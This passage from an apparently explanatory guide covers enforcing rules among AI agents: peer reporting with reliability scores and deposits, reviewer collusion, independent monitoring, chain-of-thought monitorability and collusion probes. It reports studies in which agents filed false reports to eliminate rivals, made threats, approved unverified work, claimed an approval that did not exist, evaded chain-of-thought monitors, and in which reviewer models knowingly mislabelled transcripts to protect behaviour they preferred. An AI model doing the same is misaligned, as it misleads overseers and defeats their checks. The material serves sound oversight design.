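An agent that does look for breaches may report ones that never happened. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt simulated three environments in which agents could report one another:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents advertised products and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users, under rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards.
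- In the chatbot market, pairs of agents answered the same request and five simulated users voted for the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish. If they caught too many, the stock could collapse for everyone.

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds and had equal numbers of good and bad agents. Ye and Steinhardt created the bad agents by training a model on harmful advice and insecure code or by instructing it to win at all costs. Some of the instructions also hinted at abusing reports or openly suggested it. The training data had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots, fishing or reporting.

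At first, any report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the trained bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, although nobody had trained or told them to use reports this way. A few threatened competitors or tried to recruit other agents to file reports.

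The same trained agents reported mostly real violations in the fishery, probably because a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, while a fishing agent benefits most from removing whoever is overfishing. An agent's self-interest can therefore make its reports more accurate or less accurate. The supplier's sales agent has little to gain from inventing a late notice if doing so would lose it a customer. A second purchasing agent competing for the same budget could gain from inventing an unapproved order.

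This pattern did not hold for agents instructed to win at all costs. They filed false reports even in the fishery, where most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Scoring the reporters

An obvious fix is to verify each report before removing anyone. Ye and Steinhardt did this with a small language model that read the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reasons. Verification worked at least as well as automatic removal in all 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. However, it requires a model call for every report, and an agent whose report fails verification can file another in the next round.

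Removing agents that file rejected reports stops this, but also punishes honest mistakes. The more successful mechanisms therefore keep a reliability score for each reporter. The score starts at 2/3 and, in the basic version, equals

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. When an agent reports another, its score is added to the accused agent's suspicion total. The verifier looks at the case only once that total reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report triggers a check immediately, while an agent with a lower score needs support from other reports.

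An agent could exploit the basic version by mixing true reports with false ones. In the stronger version, each false report costs more than the one before, and the score becomes

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Suppose *k* is 3, a value the paper uses for illustration, and the invoice agent reports the purchasing agent for an unapproved order. The verifier finds a valid approval and rejects the report. The invoice agent's score falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + 3), or 1/3. After a second rejected report, it falls to 2/(3 + 9), or about 0.17, compared with 0.40 in the basic version. To return to 2/3, the agent would need six confirmed reports after one rejected report, and 18 after two.

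The next table compares how well the mechanisms worked against the trained bad agents. A value of 1 means that a mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher values mean that it was better at removing bad agents while keeping good ones.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Verify each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
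| Verify, and remove agents that file rejected reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The score with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of them it needed less computation than verifying every report. The best mechanism removed the same share of bad agents as automatic removal did, but only half the share of good ones. Removing false reporters outright did best against several kinds of agents whose instructions mentioned abusing reports. In the chatbot market, though, it did worse than chance against the trained agents, so it is risky for an operator that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face.

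In the experiments, another language model decided which agents had broken the rules, and a more expensive model agreed with its verdicts on 81% to 89% of agents. The experiments also have an unusually high share of bad agents. In a company where nearly all agents comply, most false reports might be honest mistakes, and the escalating penalties could silence a careful agent that misread two approvals.

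A low score can also delay the response to a true report. If the invoice agent's score has dropped to 1/3 and it then reports a real unapproved order for 14,000 euros, nobody checks the report until a second one arrives. The suppliers' cancellation periods are short, so the company might verify every report about a large order and use the scores only to decide which smaller orders to check first.

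### Deposits and bounties

A company can also require reporters to put money at risk. Suppose a reporter pays a deposit *D*, gets it back with a bounty *R* if the verifier confirms the report, and loses it otherwise. If the verifier wrongly confirms false reports with probability *p*, a false report loses money on average when

*p* × *R* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* < *D* / (*R* + *D*).

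True reports are profitable on average only if the verifier confirms them with a probability *q* above the same threshold, *D* / (*R* + *D*), and the expected gain must also cover the cost of finding the breach. With a deposit of 500 euros and a bounty of 1,000, the threshold is one third. If the verifier confirms 10% of false reports and 90% of true ones, a false report loses 350 euros on average and a true report earns 850. If the verifier can't tell true reports from false ones, no choice of deposit and bounty can make true reports profitable and false ones unprofitable.

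*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies deposits to groups of robots and other agents that secretly cooperate against the rules. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. To report its partners, an agent puts down a reporting deposit equal to its honesty deposit, and it then receives the partners' deposits as a bounty. The honesty deposits must be large enough that the bounty exceeds what the agent could earn by continuing to collude.

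Under their rules, the bounty grows in step with the deposit, so even a very large deposit does not always make false reports unprofitable, contrary to what they argue. An agent that accuses four others risks one deposit to win four, so false reports are profitable if the verifier accepts more than one in five, however large the deposits are. To deter false reports against large groups, the company would have to raise the reporting deposit separately or cap the bounty.

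In simulations of one reporting scheme, ten agents based on language models shared a pool of tasks, and two to five of them could collude. Agents that filed false reports earned about 6,000 units, compared with 7,000 for honest agents. But the verifier confirmed only the one genuine report in each of these runs, so the simulations don't show how the scheme performs when false reports sometimes succeed.

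Liu and colleagues' scheme also pays nothing for reports that arrive after the damage has begun. This stops an agent from profiting from collusion first and collecting the bounty later. The verifier waits to see whether the accused agents behave as the report predicted. If they drop the plan, the report counts as false and the reporter can lose its deposit, even though the report may have prevented the damage. The rule against paying for late reports also works poorly for the purchasing agent, since the invoice agent usually learns of an unapproved order only after the purchasing agent has placed it. Paying uninvolved agents a smaller bounty for late reports would keep some incentive to come forward.

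### Why partners keep quiet

Agents that know of a breach may not report it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* tested whether expecting an audit would change this. Among agents with a cheating teammate, 31.0% mentioned the cheating in their final report when they expected an auditor and 29.0% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model an agent ran on made a much bigger difference. Agents may also join in a breach, as they did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

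An agent may not report a breach because other agents could retaliate. Liu and colleagues hide the reporter with a ring signature, which shows cryptographically that a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. In a group of ten agents, a guess at the reporter's identity has a 10% chance of being right. Removing this protection raised the collusion rate among DeepSeek agents from 63% to 85% when the honesty deposit was 1,000. Anonymity makes it harder to keep reliability scores for reporters, though a company could give each agent a lasting pseudonym for its reports.

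Competition authorities encourage cartel members to report each other by offering leniency. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a price cartel to the European Commission, which fined the other members 2.93 billion euros. The first company to confess gets the largest benefit, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

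Idowu and colleagues propose the same race for AI agents. The first agent to hand over the relevant logs would escape the penalty, and later reports would earn less leniency. They also describe Banerjee's rule for agents that set prices. An operator guarantees the income of the first agent to undercut an agreed price, but pays only if the other agents punish it by cutting their own prices. If the guarantee is credible, the agreement collapses at once and the operator never pays.

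Schemes that reward agents for confessing to collusion have several weaknesses. Agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An operator can also reset or copy an agent, which may separate it from its record of past collusion. The most fundamental weakness is that agents may have learned to cooperate against the rules without representing this as collusion, so they would have nothing to confess, although an outside detector might still notice the pattern.

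### Two agents that approve each other's work

Agents can begin to collude without planning to deceive anyone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) builds on an environment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents, Alice and Bob, repeatedly check each other's work. Each agent decides whether a piece of Python code contains a bug, and the other agent then accepts or rejects that work.

The rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of what the partner did. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each message can hold only 200, so an agent can comply only by rejecting. The reward usually favors accepting, however, because an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether its partner's work was correct. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept, and considers collusion to have formed after two such episodes.

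The experiment saved 15 such histories for each of three models and continued each one under different conditions. Because each comparison starts from the same history, any differences come from the new condition rather than from how the collusion began. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
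|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A fresh agent replaced one partner; the reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| A fresh agent replaced one partner; the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
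| Both agents lost their memory; the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but the collusion could continue after the reward stopped. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

When the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended mutual acceptance, but only because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini, compared with 2 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

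The habit of colluding persisted in the agents' memory. Deleting just one part of that memory (the past chat, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts) left some collusion in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. A company that resets only the chat history may therefore leave the behaviour in place. It should also save a copy of the memory before wiping it, because an auditor may need the copy to find out which earlier approvals were worthless.

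The most useful result came when Cahyono repaired the channel so that agents could send complete logs, and planted faulty work for Alice to review. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for two models and 2 of 45 for the third. They had been approving summaries because they couldn't get the evidence the rule required, and they used that evidence once it was available.

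This makes "collusion" a rather harsh name for how the behaviour started, and agents that hide deliberate misconduct might not improve so easily. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, short runs and pairs that had colluded early. But companies can easily create the same situation by accident. If the invoice agent cannot see the list of approvals and its operator rewards it for fast payments, it must either block every large invoice or take the purchasing agent's word that a manager approved it. The company should check that every reviewer can get the evidence it needs before looking for agents with bad intentions.

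### What to verify before acting

An agent reporting a peer should say which rule the peer broke, what it did and when, and where the evidence is. A verifier can take a minute to check a report such as "Order 4417 for 14,000 euros, placed Monday at 9:00, has no entry in the list of approvals," but "The purchasing agent ignores approvals" doesn't identify an order to check.

Whoever verifies the report must fetch the records from their source, not from copies the reporter attached. For the pumps, this means taking the acceptance email from the mail server and the list of approvals from the system that stores it. The same applies to the accused agent's defence. In one negotiation Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval where the record should have been.

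The verifier also has to look for innocent explanations. The manager may have approved the purchase under the supplier's former name, or the emergency exception for stopped production may have applied. The verifier can find such explanations quickly by asking the purchasing agent, as long as its answer points to a record that somebody can check.

Several reports of the same claim may be no stronger than one. If three agents repeat what the invoice agent told them, the company still has one observation. In the runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, one agent mistakenly claimed that it had no access to a resource, the whole team accepted this, and no agent tried again. The verifier should therefore trace each report to what its author saw for itself.

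If a reporter has an interest in the outcome, the company should check the report carefully but not dismiss it. In the fishery, even the bad agents that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on harmful advice and insecure code reported mostly real violations. If the records don't show whether a breach occurred, the company should keep the case open and leave the reporter's score unchanged. Treating an unproven report as false would discourage agents from reporting breaches that are hard to prove.

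Fixed software can do much of this for rule (a), and it should be able to suspend the order while it checks, because a warning between agents has no effect if the recipient can ignore it. In one scenario from the same study, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and sent the instruction "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. Suspending an order for an hour usually does little harm and is easy to undo, whereas shutting down the purchasing agent because of an unverified report would give a competitor what it wanted.

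For rule (b), the verifier has to check both whether the purchasing agent sent the notice and whether the supplier's agent received it. The supplier's agent may truthfully report that no notice arrived when the purchasing agent sent one on time but a spam filter removed it. Whether that is a breach depends on whether the company's deadline applies to sending or to receipt.

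## Running an independent monitoring service

If neither the purchasing agent nor any other agent reports the pump order, the company can still find the breach by checking every purchase itself. A monitoring service does this continuously. It has to receive the order and the list of approvals, compare them with rule (a), and alert somebody while the supplier still accepts cancellations.

### Observers, monitor and alerts

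*A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* (Modgil and colleagues, 2009) divides monitoring between observers, which report what agents do, and monitors, which determine whether those actions comply with a norm. Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues tried the design in a simulation of aircraft engine maintenance (*Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*).

In this system, the parties to a contract agree on observers that they trust to report accurately. For example, the bank reports whether a repair shop has paid for its parts, because the shop and the parts supplier could each have a reason to misreport the payment. The monitor stores each norm as a small diagram of states. When a request to repair an engine arrives, the monitor creates a copy of the diagram for that engine and moves the copy to "violated" if seven days pass without a repair. It tracks time using regular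 time messages and notifies a manager of each violation.

The ordering system, the mail server and the approval system could serve as observers for the purchasing agent. Keeping them separate from the monitor lets the company check whether a wrong alert arose because an observer reported a false fact or because the monitor misapplied the rule.

An alert that only names the broken rule gives the manager little help in deciding what to do. In one simulated case, the monitor could at first report only that the shop had received a request, ordered a part and missed the deadline. Meneguzzi and colleagues then had it track events that the contract didn't regulate, such as suppliers' bids and promised delivery dates, and link them to the violation. The longer explanation helped show whether the shop had good reason to choose that supplier. In another case, neither permitted supplier could deliver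 the part in time and the contract prohibited using the third, so changing the contract was perhaps the best remedy. An alert about the pumps could likewise mention that the agent had asked for approval and received no answer. However, the simulation assumed complete observation and reliable observers, and a company can't count on having either.

The alert should go to somebody who can cancel the order, or to a deputy if that person doesn't respond. Snowflake, a cloud data company that monitors agents on its own systems, requires its reviewers to give a reason for every decision and doesn't let anyone overwrite earlier decisions. Its design also treats dropped inputs, empty answers and software errors as open cases that somebody must resolve. Otherwise, a monitor that crashed while reading the pump order would look the same as one that found nothing wrong.

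### What makes the service independent

The monitoring service and the agent need different operators. If a purchasing department runs both, a manager waiting for a delivery can switch off a rule that keeps holding up orders. An outside vendor avoids this problem, but a vendor that also sells the agent has a commercial reason not to find breaches.

The monitor also needs its own credentials. The agent's account should have no access to the monitor's rules, stored observations or alerts. The monitor's account should be able to read the ordering system but not place orders. If the company wants the monitor to suspend suspicious orders, it can grant that one permission separately.

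A separately operated monitor still depends on the agent if the agent supplies its data. The service should instead collect orders from the ordering system, emails from the mail server and, where possible, confirmations from suppliers. The developer of the agent's model may also be able to supply data. For example, Snowflake plans to use signals from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which reviews activity automatically without requiring OpenAI to keep the customer's content. These signals come from outside the company using the agent, but their provider also developed the model under review, so they work better alongside other sources than alone.

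If a language model judges the conduct, it should be a different model from the one behind the agent. Khullar and colleagues found that models go easier on their own actions, and the agent and the judge might also miss the same breach if they run on the same model. A different model from the same developer may not be different enough, since five models from one developer made the same kind of mistake in an experiment described below.

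### Three ways to check the purchasing agent

The service can apply fixed rules to the agent's tool calls, have a model read the whole trace of inputs, calls and results, or let that model read the agent's chain of thought as well. The table shows how these checks would work for the purchasing agent.

| | Fixed rules on tool calls | Model that reads the trace without the reasoning | Model that also reads the chain of thought |
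|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | An order for 14,000 euros with no matching approval; the opening of a personnel file | A quote accepted by email; an approval that was meant for another purchase | A written plan to split an order; a rule that the agent quoted and then ignored |
| Misses | Acts outside the logged calls; anything that needs interpretation | Facts missing from the trace; some patterns across distant events | Intentions that the agent doesn't write down |
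| Cost | Little computing, but people must write and update the rules | At least one model call per trace, and more for long traces | More text to read, and access to the agent's reasoning |
| Delay | None if the check runs before the call | Seconds or minutes after a step, or hours if the company reviews traces overnight | About the same, but the plan may appear before the act |

Fixed rules work best when the deciding fact is available as data, as in Hua and colleagues' evaluation. If the fact is in a chat or an email, a model can read the message and recognise that "we'll take them" commits the company. But the model may get this wrong, and may give a different answer when it reads the same message again.

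Having a capable model read every trace is expensive, so Snowflake uses a small model to screen all traces and a stronger one to examine those flagged. But the stronger model never examines a breach that the small one misses. If the screen misses 20% of breaches, the whole service misses at least 20%, however good the stronger model is.

The purchasing company could run fixed rules on every call, have a model read each email to a supplier before it goes out, and review full traces overnight. The overnight review could still catch the pump order in time to cancel it, but would come too late to stop the agent from opening a personnel file. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi study the general version of this choice in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, where each available monitor has a cost and can determine only part of the situation.

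### Using logic for rules about time

Language models are less reliable when a rule depends on the order of events that are far apart. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith adapted older methods for monitoring business processes to language-model agents in *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems* (ICML workshop, 2025). Their fuller paper, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), explains and tests the method. One of its example rules, which forbids processing a transaction above 10,000 dollars without human authorisation, closely resembles rule (a).

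In this method, a language model labels each step with simple facts, such as "the agent commits more than 10,000 euros" or "a manager has approved this purchase". An ordinary program then checks these labels against a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else.

After every step, the program rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For the pumps, it starts with "no commitment before approval". If the agent only asks for a quote, the rule stays the same. If the manager approves, nothing remains to check and the verdict is "satisfied". If the agent commits first, no later event can satisfy the rule and the verdict is "violated". The program stores each step that changed the rule, so an alert can point to the email that committed the company. A second version restarts after each violation.

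Alamdari and colleagues prove that the program never reports a false violation if all the labels are correct. But labels can be wrong. If the model labels a manager's "looks good" about the quote's layout as an approval, the program will pass the purchase.

The researchers compared this method with language models that judged complete logs on their own. The logs came from agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments, all under rules about the order of their actions. With labels from even small models, the program found violations more accurately than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble connecting events rather than recognising them.

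In a second experiment, models read artificial traces of random events and judged whether one event ever followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. The strongest models remained accurate at long distances but became less accurate when the condition was more complicated. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules to check at once rose to 20. A purchasing trace could easily contain hundreds of steps between a message about a delay and the notice to the supplier, so it makes sense to check rule (b) with a clock and a program.

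The comparison on agent logs may somewhat favour the method, because the correct answers came from the same program run with perfect labels. The judges had to match those answers, including the program's way of restarting after a violation. The tests also used games and simulations, where what happened is much clearer than in a company's email. But the second experiment didn't involve the program, and it found the same weakness in the models.

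### Predicting a breach

The same program can also check actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Before the agent's next step, the monitor has a model generate several possible continuations and tests each against the rule. If the agent accepts the supplier's quote without approval in six of ten continuations, the estimated risk is 60%, and the monitor can step in before the agent sends the email.

Alamdari and colleagues predicted three steps ahead and tried three interventions. The first generated five versions of the next step and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. The second reminded the agent of the part of the rule that was still pending. The third replaced the agent's next step with one from a copy of the model whose only task was to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents performed their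 tasks about as well as before.

The predicted continuations contain no new messages from outside, so the monitor can't predict that the purchasing agent's supplier will offer a discount for an answer within the hour. Generating several continuations at every step also multiplies the computation required. And Alamdari and colleagues avoided models so capable that violations became rare. With an agent that nearly always complies, most predicted breaches could be false, and each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

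Intervening can also make the company's records misleading. If the monitor replaces every email that would have broken rule (a) and doesn't record the change, the agent appears to comply perfectly. The company should log each intervention with the step it replaced, because an agent that needs correcting every week may not be suitable for the job.

### Reading the chain of thought

If the agent places two orders for 7,000 euros, only its reasoning might show that it split the purchase to stay below the limit. Reasoning can also reveal a breach before it happens, as it did in Lee and colleagues' study. If the agent misunderstands the rule, or doesn't write about it, reading its reasoning adds little.

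Researchers call this text's usefulness "monitorability". The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, treats it as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests measuring it directly, by testing how well monitors that read the reasoning catch misbehaving agents in simulated environments. It also suggests stress tests to see whether models can hide harmful reasoning, including when they know they are being monitored.

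It takes less work to measure the text of the reasoning itself. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything they would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks, but a model that explains its mathematics fully may still leave out why it skipped an approval. Emmons and colleagues say that their method measures only how models reason by default and doesn't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

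In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. On one measure, the model scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI tested it under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which testers gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

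OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that this finding rests largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

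That last finding is good news, but it doesn't cancel out the loss of monitorability. Suppose an old model commits 100 breaches a year and the monitor misses 10% of them, while a new model commits 50 and the monitor misses 30%. Total breaches fall by half, but undetected breaches rise from 10 to 15.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI also promised to deploy the model with "additional chain-of-thought monitoring". More monitoring can compensate for a weaker signal only when the reasoning still contains some evidence of a breach. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about looped Transformers, which process information internally by running it through the same network layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about companies extending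 the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

An update to the agent's model could weaken the purchasing company's monitor even if the monitor doesn't change. The company can test for this by staging the same breaches before and after each update, and running the monitor once with the agent's reasoning and once without it. The difference in the number of breaches caught shows how much the reasoning contributes. The company should never treat reasoning that mentions no breach as evidence of compliance, and it should keep fixed rules for anything those rules can check.

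### Why most alerts can be false

The rarer breaches are, the lower a monitor's precision, as the example of the 200 purchases showed. Suppose the company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a year and 100 of them contain a breach. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant runs.

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a breach | 100 | 90 | 10 |
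| Without a breach | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are real, a precision of about 8%. If each alert takes ten minutes to examine, reviewers spend more than 180 hours to find those 90 breaches. In general, if *b* is the share of runs with a breach, *d* the share of breaches the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

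Catching more breaches hardly improves precision. Even a monitor that caught all 100 breaches would reach only about 9%, because the 999 false alarms would remain. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with detection still at 90%, would raise precision to about 47%. A vendor that advertises "90% detection" without a false-alarm rate therefore omits the figure that determines most of the reviewers' workload.

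A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it dismisses 95% of them and keeps 90% of the real alerts, 81 real and about 50 false alerts remain, a precision of about 62%, but the service now misses 19 breaches instead of 10. The second check also needs information that the first one lacked. If both models read the same log entry and neither has the list of approvals, the second will probably flag the same innocent purchases.

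Snowflake's reviewers examined 610 sessions that the company's detector had flagged in internal data and confirmed 21 of them, or 3.4%. Another two were candidates, 26 needed more context, and 561 were authorised work. Even if all 28 unsettled cases were real, the precision would be only 8%. Snowflake reported these figures about its own product and says they don't measure accuracy in production, since the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. They also don't measure how many breaches the detector missed. The detector looks mainly for cyber misuse by users, and Snowflake doesn't present it as a general detector of agents that exceed their instructions.

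Most of the false alerts came from legitimate work that looked dangerous, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. To settle these cases, the reviewers had to find out who had set the objective, whether the activity stayed within an authorised limit and whether it had any real effect. They couldn't rely on the commands alone or on the model's confidence in its own verdict.

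Snowflake later described a two-stage version that automatically receives some of this context, including people's roles and what they are authorised to do. In a trial on about 6,000 sessions from people who test security by attacking systems, the first stage found suspicious activity by every participant. The second stage took their authorisation into account and raised no alerts. In about 12,000 traces from a control group of engineers, the service flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms about ordinary software development.

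The service now processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, a manageable load of at most about 36 alerts. However, the flag rate could also be low because the service misses breaches. In the trials, three other models reviewed all the traces and people examined only the cases on which the models disagreed, so no person would have seen a breach that all three models missed. The absence of alerts about the security testers is also ambiguous, because a service that is too lenient with authorised people would raise no alerts even when one of them exceeded the authorisation.

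For rule (a), the most useful context is the list of approvals, the manager's current role and any emergency exception in force. Without this context, a model might flag every large or urgent order. The context should come from the company's own systems, because an agent that supplied it could get an alert dismissed by declaring its own purchase "authorised".

### Testing a monitor on the right cases

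A company that buys a monitor has to rely partly on published error rates, which can look much better than they should. For example, some detectors of secret collusion among agents use probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its words. Published probes have separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested what such probes detect. Groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In some groups, one or more agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option. The paper reports many results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

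One study found that evaluations often score a discussion after the vote, when the result already reveals the collusion. A trivial rule that flags any group with a vote for the worse option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote. The scores of two language models that judged the conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. A monitor of the purchasing agent could have the same advantage in a test if the traces include a later entry such as "order cancelled, approval missing".

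Earlier tests also compared agents that had instructions to collude with agents that had none, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the instructions but refused to follow them. The published type of probe did no better than chance at distinguishing these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another detector, which they rebuilt from its published description, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

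A probe trained with refusers among the innocent examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC dropped to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the text the model was processing. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups in which the instructed agents never acted on their instructions. The drop was smaller in tests on other models and on a code-review task, to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instructions explain most of the result but probably not all of it.

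The comparison with monitors that read the conversation also has a problem, because the conversation often contained nothing to find. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe's large advantage therefore doesn't show that the text monitors were poorly built.

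Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that all received the same instructions and chose for themselves whether to collude. It could still distinguish the agents that colluded from those that didn't after the instructions were gone, with an AUROC of 0.73. Probes also identified agents that had acquired a collusive goal through training, without instructions, with an AUROC of 0.995. But the probe trained on free choices caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it performed the same way on the 100,000 runs above, it would produce 45 real alerts and 999 false ones. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its agent's model usually doesn't have.

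Any monitor can mistake a refusal for a breach. Suppose a supplier writes to the purchasing agent, "Skip the approval this time and we'll ship today," and the agent refuses and waits for the manager. A monitor that reacts to the supplier's sentence would flag this run, although the agent did what it should. The company should include such runs in its test set, along with honest purchases that look unusual. It should score the monitor using only the information the monitor would have had while an alert was still useful.

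### Reviewer models that return the wrong label

Reviewing models can fail to notice or understand something, but they can also recognise the correct answer and give a different one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons. The instructions involved surveillance of citizens or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The models had to state only whether the agent had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

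The reviewers also learned that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Under these conditions, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of their answers. In some of the reasoning, the reviewer acknowledged the refusal but chose "compliant" to protect behaviour it considered right. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of their answers.

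Lynch and colleagues tested whether the consequence caused the wrong labels by reversing it. They told the reviewers that developers would use the transcripts labelled "compliant", rather than "non-compliant", as examples of what future models should not do. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3%, and Claude Mythos Preview's fell from 86% to 17%. When the prompt mentioned no consequence, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 28% of its answers, often because it treated a justified refusal as compliance with some higher rule.

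A stricter definition, which stated that any refusal counts as non-compliant, even an ethical one, reduced the Claude models' rate of wrong labels to between 7% and 23%. However, several of them now often declined to answer, and Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 76% of cases. In another test, Lynch and colleagues kept the original definition but allowed "decline to label" as an answer. The Claude models mostly chose it, but they gave wrong labels in 4% to 27% of cases and never gave the correct one.

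These rates don't predict how often a reviewer would mislabel ordinary purchases, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and selected transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Other developers' models might do equally badly on transcripts about values they tend to defend, so the figures can't be used to rank models either. A model has little reason to mislabel an unapproved order for pumps. But if the company told an agent to list the employees who belong to a union and the agent refused, a reviewer might label the refusal as compliance. The company then wouldn't learn that the agent had disobeyed, or that somebody had given it a questionable instruction.

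The company can reduce this risk by asking the reviewer a narrow factual question, such as whether a manager's approval preceded the order, without saying what will follow from the answer. The reviewer should be able to answer "cannot decide", and the service should send those cases to a person instead of counting them as compliant. The company should also mix in cases whose correct labels it already knows, including some where the agent broke a rule for a sympathetic reason. If the reviewer gets the pump orders right but the sympathetic cases wrong, people should judge the sympathetic cases instead.

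## Auditing by people

Human auditors do three jobs. They review the cases that the monitoring service sends them when a reviewing model can't determine whether the purchasing agent broke a rule. They also read random samples of the agent's runs, most of which nobody has flagged. When something has gone wrong, they reconstruct what happened.

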